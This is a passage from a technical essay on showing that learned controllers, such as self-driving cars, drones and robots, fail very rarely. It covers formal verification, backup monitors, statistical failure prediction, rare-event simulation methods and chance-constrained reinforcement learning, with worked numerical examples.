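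In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved several properties of these networks. For example, most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Their program, Reluplex, searched for an input that would break the rule. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex split the search into a neuron's two cases only when it had to. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the rule. Otherwise the search finds one that does, as happened for some of the properties.

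Those proofs covered individual pieces of advice, not whole flights. In 2022 Bak and Tran examined what happens when an aircraft follows the networks' advice over time. The networks had satisfied many sensible rules, but Bak and Tran still found situations that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that flies straight.

Later tools can analyse image networks with millions of parameters, but mostly to prove narrow claims, typically that no tiny change to the pixels of a given photograph will change the network's answer. This doesn't show that the answer is right, or that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a different photograph. A general proof of correct perception would need a specification of, for example, which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody can write one.

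Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain errors, and that every proof is about a formal description of a system and its surroundings. If the description leaves out something that happens in the real world, a correct proof gives no protection against it.

### Verified backup controllers

A simple backup controller is often easier to verify than the learned controller it takes over from. In this arrangement, called a simplex architecture, a monitor checks each action the learned controller proposes and allows it only if the backup could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it can still do so.

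For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another two metres before the next check, so the monitor must start braking before a stationary obstacle is about 35 metres away. If the car starts safely and every permitted action leaves it able to stop, it never reaches the obstacle, however badly the learned controller drives. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 67 metres to stop and the proof no longer applies.

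Mobileye's rules extend this reasoning to other road users. They define safe distances and the correct response when a distance becomes unsafe, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows them will never be to blame for an accident. The proof depends on assumptions about how other people behave. One example assumes that a person standing on a residential road reacts within half a second and accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared, so the car only has to keep 50 centimetres clear. If the person moved further than that and the car hit them, the car would not be to blame under the rules, but the collision would still count towards a catastrophe rate.

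The paper also acknowledges that accidents could result from hardware faults, software bugs or sensing mistakes. Sensing is the most serious problem for learned systems, because a monitor that uses the same cameras as the learned controller can't brake for a pedestrian that neither of them detects.

Simple monitors are also easier to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, points out that if only a few million different inputs should trigger a safety action, a tester can try all of them. This would show that the monitor always acts when it should, but the tester would still have to consider what happens when it acts unnecessarily. A monitor that works from camera images has far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively.

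### Predicting failures with a statistical guarantee

When developers can't write exact safety rules, they can train a second network to predict when the first will fail. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes such a predictor for a drone that had to avoid obstacles. The predictor used the drone's four most recent depth images, and if it predicted a crash, the drone stopped and landed. The drone took half a second to stop, so the warning had to come at least half a second before the crash.

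They trained the predictor in 20,000 simulated environments and used half of them to calculate its guarantee. With probability 1 − α, the predictor's true error rate is at most

training error + √[(D + ln(2√N/α)) / 2N],

where N is the number of environments and D measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point. The guarantee applies to new environments drawn at random from the same source as the training ones.

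In the standard setting, the drone crashed in 25.3% of simulated environments without the predictor. The predictor was guaranteed to be wrong in at most 12.8% of environments, and it was wrong in 10.1%. In 15 flights with a real drone, it gave one false alarm and missed no crashes. However, a computer generated the depth images from obstacle positions tracked by motion capture, so the flights tested the predictor on a real drone's movements but not on real camera images.

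A guarantee of this form is too weak for very rare failures. With 10,000 environments and α = 0.01, the square-root term is at least 2.2%, even for a predictor that makes no mistakes in training. Reducing it to 0.01% would take nearly 800 million environments.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a failure predictor when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 99.99% of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive separate limits on missed failures and false alarms.

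The share of failures that the predictor misses is more useful for estimating a catastrophe rate. If the predictor misses 10% of the policy's failures, and stopping always prevents the rest, the failure rate falls tenfold. This calculation doesn't assume that the policy and the predictor fail independently, because the 10% is measured on cases where the policy failed. But measuring that share takes many such cases, and if the policy almost never fails, collecting them takes as long as the test the developer wanted to avoid.

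## Can simulation count rare failures faster?

A simulated car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, but random simulation takes just as many runs as real testing. If a tester estimates a failure probability p by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs, N, the standard error is about 1/√(Np) of the true value when p is small. Reducing it to 10% takes

N = 100 / p

runs, enough to see about 100 failures. For p = 10⁻⁶ this is 100 million runs, and for p = 10⁻⁹ it is 100 billion. At one second each, 100 billion runs would keep 1,000 computers busy for about three years.

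Faster methods make failures more common in the simulation and then correct the estimate for this.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester replaces the normal distribution of situations, P, with a distribution q in which dangerous situations are more common. The estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) × [W(x₁)C(x₁) + … + W(xₙ)C(xₙ)], where W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

C(x) is 1 if run x ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, and W(x) is the run's weight. If q makes a situation 1,000 times as common as normal, a crash there counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every run that could end in a failure. Researchers also use such weights to evaluate a new policy from data logged under an old one.

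Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian on 10% of those trips. The crash probability is 10⁻⁵ per trip, so random simulation would need 10 million trips to estimate it to within 10%. If the tester instead puts the pedestrian in half of the trips, each of those trips has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 1,000 trips, 500 include the pedestrian and about 50 end in a crash, which gives an estimate of

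50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵.

The standard error is about 14%, and 1,900 trips would bring it down to 10%.

Now suppose the car also can't detect a white trailer against a bright sky. This situation comes up in one trip in 25,000, never together with the pedestrian, and always causes a crash, so the true crash probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The tester doesn't know about the problem, so trailers appear only at their normal frequency, and there is a 98% chance that none appears in the 1,000 trips. In that case, the tester reports a crash probability of 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true value, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. In the other 2% of cases, a trailer crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻³, which is 40 times too high. The estimates average to the correct value over many such tests, although nearly every one is badly wrong.

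The 500 trips without the pedestrian put an upper limit on the rate of other kinds of crash, but by the rule of three that limit is as high as 0.6% per trip. Importance sampling can quickly measure the rate of failures that the tester knows how to provoke, but it can't rule out unknown ones any faster than random testing.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs. Such bounds generally weaken as the largest possible weight grows, and the weights are largest for situations that the tester has not made more common.

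### The cross-entropy method

The ideal q would contain only failures, in their normal proportions. A single run would then give the exact answer, but constructing this distribution requires already knowing p. The cross-entropy method approximates the distribution in stages. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to highway driving, measuring danger by the shortest time to collision in each run.

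They started by simulating a few thousand runs of normal traffic and picking out the most dangerous 1%. They then adjusted the positions, speeds and driving styles of the other cars to make runs like these more likely, using importance weights so that common dangers counted for more than unlikely ones. After repeating this many times, they used the resulting distribution for importance sampling.

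The simulation put the car under test on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, whose driving styles were learned from recordings of real traffic. In the adjusted traffic, other cars boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation.

The gain is smaller once the runs used to adjust the traffic are counted. For an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, 100,000 runs of the adjusted traffic gave a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ for 100,000 random runs. But adjusting the traffic had taken another 500,000 runs. Random simulation would have been better for this event, because 600,000 random runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The cross-entropy method is more worthwhile for rarer events, or when testers can reuse the same traffic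 for several versions of a car.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, the tester can score each run by the smallest gap between the car and anything else, and use a series of shrinking gaps as levels. The tester spaces the levels so that one in ten of the runs that reach each level also reach the next. A crash with a probability of 10⁻⁹ then takes nine such steps, since 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

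The tester might begin with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The tester then copies these with small random changes, rejecting any copy whose gap is too large, to produce 1,000 new runs at the first level, then keeps the closest 100 of these and repeats the process. Multiplying the fractions that reach each level gives the crash probability. If all the runs were independent, a standard error of 10% would require about 8,100 runs per level, or 73,000 in total. Random runs alone would require 100 billion for the same error. A real test needs more than 73,000 runs because copies resemble their originals.

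The method works only if the score gets steadily worse on the way to a failure. If a car never detects one kind of obstacle but brakes early for all others, its near misses may not help predict the crash. The runs can also become too similar. If tailgating causes all the closest calls at an early level, later levels may contain only tailgating crashes, and the estimate will be too low.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, reports that practitioners already use techniques like subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting. Practitioners said a key limitation is the large number of variables needed to describe a traffic scene.

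### Finding a failure is easier than estimating its rate

Some failures, such as a robot falling over, either happen or don't, so they provide no useful score. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After almost 300,000 training episodes, it fell only once in 110,000 episodes. This gave them too few falls to learn from, so they trained a fall-prediction network on data from earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often.

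They searched for a failure by sampling many starting positions and running the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk. They estimated the failure rate by importance sampling, using the predicted risks to choose q. They did the same for a simulated racing car that could crash into walls.

| Episodes needed | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
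| Find one fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the crash rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the fall rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a fall about 3,000 times faster, but it made estimating the fall rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, only 34 times faster. The speedup was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to include all the common ways of failing in the right proportions, while a search can stop at one failure. Uesato and colleagues knew their estimates were accurate because they had also run up to 20 million random episodes, which would be impractical with a physical robot.

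The predictor depends on earlier versions failing in ways similar to the final one. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested it on a learned braking system and found that its performance varied a lot, because policies don't improve steadily during training. It still needed only 24 episodes per failure, compared with about 30,000 for random testing and six for a statistical model of where earlier failures had occurred.

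Searches can also find failures in commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving truck in a simulation where a car cuts in front of the truck. Random errors in the truck's estimate of the car's position caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. When a reinforcement learning program chose the errors, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision, but all followed a similar pattern. Another search method found only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved more plausible errors.

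The search methods chose the errors, so neither result is a crash rate. Weighting the runs wouldn't give a rate for real roads either, because Warner and colleagues set the position errors to the largest a safety specification would allow instead of measuring a real sensor. The 2,000 random runs show only that the collision rate under those errors is below 0.15% per run. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports finding 129% more failures than random testing across two driving systems, which measures how well the search finds failures rather than how safe the systems are.

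### Training other drivers to cause crashes

Longer drives are harder to test this way because the other cars make thousands of decisions, and each one affects the weight. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, warn that importance sampling can become extremely imprecise in complex scenes, and that many methods therefore cover only short scenarios with few vehicles.

Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by changing the traffic only at critical moments. Their simulated cars drove normally most of the time, and a trained network decided when one of them should make a dangerous move. Most moments in traffic contain no danger and the network learns nothing from them, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In one experiment this eliminated more than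 99% of the time steps.

On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in normal traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, which made the method about 2,100 times faster. The weighted crash rate matched the rate from 234 million runs in normal traffic, though those runs contained only about 37 crashes. For 25-kilometre trips, the method was about 940 times faster.

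They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

In one version of the training, the network learned from the traffic it was currently controlling. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but tests with the finished traffic underestimated the crash rate. The network had probably concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others.

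### Estimating probabilities near one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output in response to a fixed prompt. They changed the model's weights to make the output more likely, sampled from the changed model, and corrected the estimate for the change in weights. They tested this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹.

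For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method averaged over 800 times the efficiency of random sampling, even counting the work of changing the model. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, though, 95% of the estimates made from 128 samples each were typically only within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵, but not to show that a system barely meets its target.

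A language model gives the exact probability of every output, so Yang and colleagues could calculate the weights exactly. Car testers have to estimate how often each traffic situation occurs, and any error in those frequencies carries over to the estimated crash rate.

### The Autoware assessment

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, which assesses Autoware, an open-source driving system. They first tested 14 basic skills in simulation. They ran each skill's 33 to 99 test cases three times, and a single collision meant failing that skill. Autoware passed six, including following another car and stopping at traffic lights. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk 79% of the time. It also failed unprotected left turns, though it crashed in fewer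 than 3% of those tests.

To estimate a crash rate, they then ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with intersections and roundabouts. Autoware crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or once every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ they give for human drivers in Michigan. In some of the crashes, Autoware had the right of way but didn't slow down for an aggressive driver. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout. Autoware's developers fixed the fault.

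The crash rate doesn't include mistakes by Autoware's cameras and other sensors, because the simulator gave the software the exact position of everything. Those mistakes would probably make the real rate higher. The rate may also not describe the current software, because Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had already reported it in the first version of their study, in May 2025.

The method paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains how the team made crashes more common. At each moment, the simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves more frequent. To predict crashes, it uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. Situations that are dangerous for human drivers therefore become more common, but mistakes that only Autoware would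 make may not.

Autoware also crashes too often to be a demanding test of the method. At its crash rate, random simulation would reach a standard error of 10% in about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

### Is the simulator accurate enough?

The main objection to all these methods is that they measure the crash rate in the simulator. If the simulated rate is one crash per 100 million miles, but the simulator leaves out flooded roads, which cause one crash per million miles, the real rate is about 100 times the estimate. More simulation won't reveal the error. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the traffic model can be accurate, but add that even an inaccurate model can help engineers find dangerous situations. Liu and Feng note that simulator errors can also make a car look less safe than it is.

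Simulators can be checked against road data. The Michigan team's simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a real rate of 3.00, and the mix of crash types was also similar. But this agreement partly results from tuning, because Liu and colleagues adjusted how often simulated drivers fail to notice a nearby vehicle until the crashes matched real statistics. The comparison also covers crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car. Liu and colleagues consider the gap between simulation and reality, in both sensor data and human behaviour, one of the most significant challenges for their method.

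Another reply is to put a limit on the simulator's error. If simulated and real versions of the same drive have different outcomes at most a fraction ε of the time, the real failure probability is at most

simulated probability + ε.

A tester could recreate 3,000 recorded drives in the simulator. If every simulated outcome matched the recorded one, the tester could say with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.1%. But showing that ε is below 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion recorded drives, as many as testing the car directly would take.

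A limit on the ratio between the real and simulated failure rates would be more useful, because it still works when the rates are very low. The tester multiplies the simulated rate by the largest factor by which any situation is more common on real roads than in the simulator, which gives an upper limit on the real rate. But the tester has to know how common the rare situations are, and the simulator has to model each one correctly.

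Replaying real fatal crashes, as Waymo did with those from Chandler, ensures the simulation includes dangers that have killed people. But the simulator still has to predict how other people would have reacted to the automated car, because it drives differently from the car it replaces. The replays also leave out crashes caused by the kinds of mistake particular to the machine, so they can't provide its total crash rate.

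A stronger check would be to simulate Waymo's software on the streets where it drives and compare the predicted number of injury crashes with the 183 recorded by June 2026. Predictions made before the driving would be especially convincing, because nobody could have adjusted the simulator to fit the result. The same check would be much weaker for fatal crashes, since Waymo had only two known ones in that period. No fleet has driven long enough to check a predicted rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour this way.

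## How does a target rate become a learning objective?

Tests and simulations measure how often a policy fails once training is over. A designer can also build the target rate into the training, by searching for the policy that earns the most reward among those that fail rarely enough:

maximise E[return] subject to P(catastrophe in an episode) ≤ δ.

The return is the total reward in an episode. The condition is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a bad event to stay below a stated number. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) requires the policy to keep the machine inside a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

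### Limiting a probability or an average

Most methods for safe learning limit the expected cost instead, which usually means the average number of unsafe steps per episode. If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, N is at least 1 whenever anything goes wrong, so

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

A designer who wants a catastrophe in at most one episode in a thousand can therefore allow an average of 0.001 unsafe steps per episode. In a 1,000-step episode, that is an average probability of one in a million per step. The usual benchmark limit of 25 gives no such protection, because a probability can't exceed 1.

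Limiting the average in this way is safe but often much stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot that strays into a hazardous area takes 50 steps to get out. If the limit is an average of 0.001 unsafe steps per episode, the robot can stray in only one episode in 50,000, although the designer would have accepted one in 1,000. Splitting δ equally between the steps in advance can waste even more. If all of a car's risk comes from ten steps at a junction in a 1,000-step episode, each of those steps gets δ/1,000, and the car can use only 1% of its allowance. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) reports that planners have traditionally split δ between steps and that they reduce the waste by repeatedly reallocating the risk.

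A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, N, is identical to a limit on the probability of failure if the learner counts only the first unsafe step, because N is then 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) did this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, by ending the episode at the first failure. Cordiano and colleagues let the episode continue but track whether it has been safe so far and whether the current step is the first violation. Methods for expected cost can then handle the chance constraint exactly.

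But under this rule, only the first failure counts, so the optimal policy ignores safety after that failure, as Cordiano and colleagues point out. If only the impact counted in a case like the Cruise crash, a learner would have no incentive to avoid dragging the victim afterwards. The designer therefore has to limit or penalise later harm separately.

Limiting the average cost doesn't always sacrifice much return. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated electricity network with a battery, where the controller had to keep the probability of excessive line overload below 0.15. The best policy under this limit had a return of 4.464, and the best policy under an expected-cost limit strict enough to guarantee the same probability had a return of 4.455, or 0.2% less. But the expected-cost method needed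 far more data. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the chance-constrained method produced a policy in 59 of 60 trials, while the expected-cost method produced none even with 10,000.

### The implied price of a catastrophe

Suppose a designer has only two policies and sets δ at 10⁻³. Policy A returns 100 per episode and fails with probability 10⁻². Policy B returns 90 and fails with probability 10⁻⁴. A breaks the limit, while B uses only a tenth of the allowance. The designer can use the rest by running A in a randomly chosen fraction q of episodes, where

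10⁻² q + 10⁻⁴ (1 − q) = 10⁻³.

This gives q = 1/11, or about 9%, and an average return of 90.9. In 11,000 episodes, A would run about 1,000 times and cause ten catastrophes, and B would run 10,000 times and cause one.

This solution implies a price for a catastrophe. If the designer subtracts a penalty λ for each one, A and B are equally good when

100 − 10⁻² λ = 90 − 10⁻⁴ λ,

so λ is 10/0.0099, or about 1,010 units of return. With a penalty of 1,000 the learner would always choose A, and with a penalty of 1,020 it would always choose B. A 2% change in the penalty therefore changes the failure rate a hundredfold, which makes a fixed penalty a poor way to reach a target rate.

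The price is the return that the designer gives up to prevent one more catastrophe, given the policies available. It doesn't measure how bad a catastrophe is. If engineers improved B so that it returned 99, the price would fall to about 101, although a catastrophe would do just as much harm. The price is still a useful check on the limit. If the return were in dollars and the catastrophe were a fatal crash, a price of $1,010 would show that the limit was far too loose.

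### Is it acceptable to randomise over risk?

The mixture of A and B meets the limit on average. If a taxi company drew a policy at random before each trip, every passenger would face the same one-in-a-thousand risk before the draw. But once the company has drawn A, that trip has a risk of one in a hundred, ten times the limit, and the company could know this before the car sets off. A regulator who applied the limit to each trip after the draw would reject the mixture. The company would also struggle to explain to a victim's family why it had used a policy a hundred times as dangerous as the alternative.

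In this example, the company can avoid the problem by always using B, which lowers the average return by only 1% and causes a tenth as many catastrophes. If the company wants some of A's extra return, it should find out where A is dangerous. If A fails mainly in rain, using it only in dry weather is much better than using it at random.

Randomising is less troubling when it affects very little of what the machine does. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result that, under certain conditions, the best policy with one constraint needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state. They searched only for policies that never randomise, partly to make the controller's behaviour predictable.

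A chance constraint can also lead to a policy that fails on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which trying adds 1 to the quantity being minimized and succeeds half the time, while giving up adds nothing. If the required success rate is 25%, the optimal policy is to flip a coin and try only on heads. A simulated delivery robot with a required success rate of 60% similarly gave up on some deliveries to save energy.

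This may be reasonable when a violation is reversible, such as letting a building get slightly too warm, but not when it is a crash. For example, the fuel left unused when a plane crashes shouldn't count as a saving. Schmid and colleagues therefore leave the costs of failed episodes out of the objective, so a low-cost failure no longer improves it. In 1,000 simulated runs, this also lowered the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7.

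### How learners search for the price

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm estimates both the expected return and the probability of eventual failure for every action in every state. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

ξ × return − failure probability.

A weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ per failure, at least when the learner discounts future rewards and failures equally. The algorithm starts with ξ at zero, where only the risk matters, to check whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ in small steps, retraining each time, until the risk exceeds the limit.

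The algorithm was tested with risk limits from 0.01 to 0.2 on a simulated chemical tank, where the controller had to keep the liquid level within bounds. In a harder version that also bounded the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk the algorithm reached was 0.062, so it would have found no acceptable policy for a limit of 0.05. Training with a fixed penalty would still have produced a policy, without showing that it broke the limit.

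Engineers who have a model of what each action leads to can use dynamic programming. Ono, Pavone and colleagues developed a chance-constrained version for robotic space exploration in 2015. For a given λ, the planner works backwards from the last step. In each state, it picks the action with the best expected return minus λ times the expected number of failures from then on. It then calculates the whole policy's risk and repeats the process with a higher λ if the risk is above δ, or a lower λ if the risk is well below δ.

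The search for λ may end at a value where two policies are equally good, but one is above the limit and the other is below it. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) mixes the two policies, as in the example with A and B.

Planning under a chance constraint is harder than ordinary planning because whether an action is too risky depends on the risks the policy takes elsewhere. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) deals with this by applying a separate condition to each possible history. Its planner took three minutes to solve a problem with more than 10¹³ states, and the solutions were usually within a few percent of the best possible return.

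Without a model, the learner has to adjust the price from experience. In the Lagrangian method, it alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(F − δ)).

F is 1 if the latest episode contained a failure and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and η to 0.002. Each failure then raises λ by 0.0019 and each safe episode lowers it by 0.0001, so λ has no net change when one episode in 20 fails.

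With only A and B to choose from, this method would keep switching between the two policies, using A about one time in 11, while the penalty for failure hovered around 1,010. The average failure rate during training would match the target, but a designer who stopped training at a random moment would have a 9% chance of ending up with A. Chen and colleagues likewise guarantee that the constraint holds on average over training, rather than for the final policy. Cordiano and colleagues argue that their version ends with a single policy that meets the limit, but their proof assumes that the risk of successive policies converges, and with A and B it wouldn't.

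### Gradients of a probability and limits on the tail

To improve a policy, the learner needs to know how small changes in its parameters would affect the failure probability. This is difficult because each episode gives only a yes-or-no result. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave an explicit formula:

∇P(safe) = E[G × (∇ log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + …)].

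Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and G is 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. After a safe episode, the learner makes all the actions it took slightly more likely.

In a 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues replaced G at each step with an estimate of the chance of staying safe from then on, as long as nothing had gone wrong so far. This lets the learner use the safe part of an episode that ends badly. They compared the two versions on a simulated lunar lander with a speed limit, aiming to stay below the limit in 95% of episodes. The original version did so in 93.3% of episodes on average, and the newer one in 95.3%. A method that limited the average amount of unsafe behaviour reached 89.0%, and one with no such limit reached 84.3%.

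A chance constraint treats a minor collision and a fatal one alike if both count as failures. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) also derives gradients for a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst few percent of episodes. If 95 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other five have costs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the overall average is 2, but the average of the worst 5% is 40. Keeping this tail average below a threshold also keeps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the threshold below 5%.

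*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adjusts λ using the tail average, and proves that this gives a stronger signal of violations than the overall average. But for an all-or-nothing catastrophe with a probability below 5%, the average over the worst 5% of episodes is 20 times the probability, so a limit on that average is equivalent to a chance constraint.

### Why learning stalls at very low rates

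Experiments with chance constraints use limits far looser than any engineering target.

| Work | Simulated task | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | Chemical tank | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Navigation, lunar lander | 0.05 |
| Schmid and colleagues | Delivery robot | 0.4 |
| Cordiano and colleagues | Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 0.1 |
| Lu and Yi | Battery on an electricity network | 0.15 |

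The strictest limit, 0.01, comes from the oldest paper. If episodes lasted one minute, it would allow 0.6 failures per hour, although most failures in these experiments are mild events such as exceeding a speed limit.

Much stricter limits would leave the learner with almost no failures to learn from. Chen and colleagues trained their navigation policy for 250,000 episodes, which would contain about 12,500 failures at a rate of 0.05. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, they would have a 78% chance of containing none. At 10⁻⁹, even a million episodes would contain no failures 99.9% of the time, and a policy that fails 100 times as often would still complete them without a failure 90% of the time.

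The penalty for a catastrophe, λ, then barely changes during training. With δ at 10⁻⁹, a million safe episodes lower λ by only a thousandth of the step size η. The penalty would normally finish almost exactly where it started, so the designer's initial guess would determine how safe the policy is, which is no better than choosing a fixed penalty.

The gradient formula has the same problem. It still changes the policy after safe episodes, but almost all of the change is noise, because every action gets equal credit. Learners usually reduce such noise by subtracting a constant from G. If the constant is 1, the estimated gradient is zero whenever no episode fails. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) similarly observes that, in safe reinforcement learning in general, safety feedback becomes sparse as violations become rare.

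Guarantees that cover all of training need even more data. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method keeps violations close to the limit throughout training if it runs enough episodes before each update. The required number of episodes grows as 1/ε², where ε is the accepted error in the estimated failure probability. Suppose the limit is 10⁻³, ε is half of that, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of error over 1,000 updates. The paper's formula then requires about 100 million episodes per update to estimate the failure probability alone, and more for its gradient.

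This figure is too high for rare failures because the formula doesn't account for how little their frequency varies by chance. Correcting this would lower the requirement to about 100,000 episodes. Mestres and colleagues also trained policies in simulation that worked on a real humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, though they acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions of their proofs.

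### Remedies and what they assume

One way to train for a very low catastrophe rate is to limit near misses, which are much more common. If one near miss in a thousand becomes a crash, limiting near misses to one episode in a thousand keeps crashes to one episode in a million. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) similarly trains the controller to stay some distance inside the real limits, and searches for the smallest margin that still keeps it within those limits with the required probability.

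The near-miss calculation assumes that the ratio of crashes to near misses stays the same, but training can change it. If most crashes involve pedestrians that the car doesn't detect, learning to brake earlier for those it does detect could cut near misses tenfold while the crash rate hardly changes.

The learner can also estimate the risk of states in which it has never failed. Chen and colleagues estimated the chance of staying safe from the distance to the nearest obstacle, using a curve with two learned parameters. With this curve, the learner can tell that one position is riskier than another even if the robot has hit nothing from either. But the curve accounts only for distance, and a fast robot one metre from a wall is in more danger than a slow one. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more general learned estimate, intended as a lower bound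 on the probability of reaching the goal safely. Any such estimate has to be extremely accurate to enforce a strict limit, because an error of 0.0001 is a hundred times a limit of 10⁻⁶.

In a simulator, training can start from dangerous states. Suppose a robot loses its balance in one episode in a thousand, and falls in one in a thousand of those cases. It falls once in a million episodes, but if training starts with the robot off balance, 100,000 episodes will contain about 100 falls. The designer has to know which states are dangerous and how often they arise in normal use, and the same gaps in that knowledge affect both this training and rare-event testing.

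Cordiano and colleagues used this approach for their obstacle-avoidance task. They drew half of their 200 training positions from close to the obstacle and estimated the risk of each move by simulating 400 random disturbances. The smallest risk this can detect is one in 400, or 0.25% per move. That may be enough for a limit of 0.1 per episode, but a limit of 10⁻⁶ would require far more simulated disturbances per move.

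A shield prevents failures during training instead of letting the policy learn from them. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the policy a risk budget and adjusts the probabilities of its actions to keep the expected cost within that budget. Its guarantee during training depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future cost. A verified backup controller doesn't depend on such an estimate, but it can't prevent failures that its sensors or model miss.

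### From a training limit to a demonstrated rate

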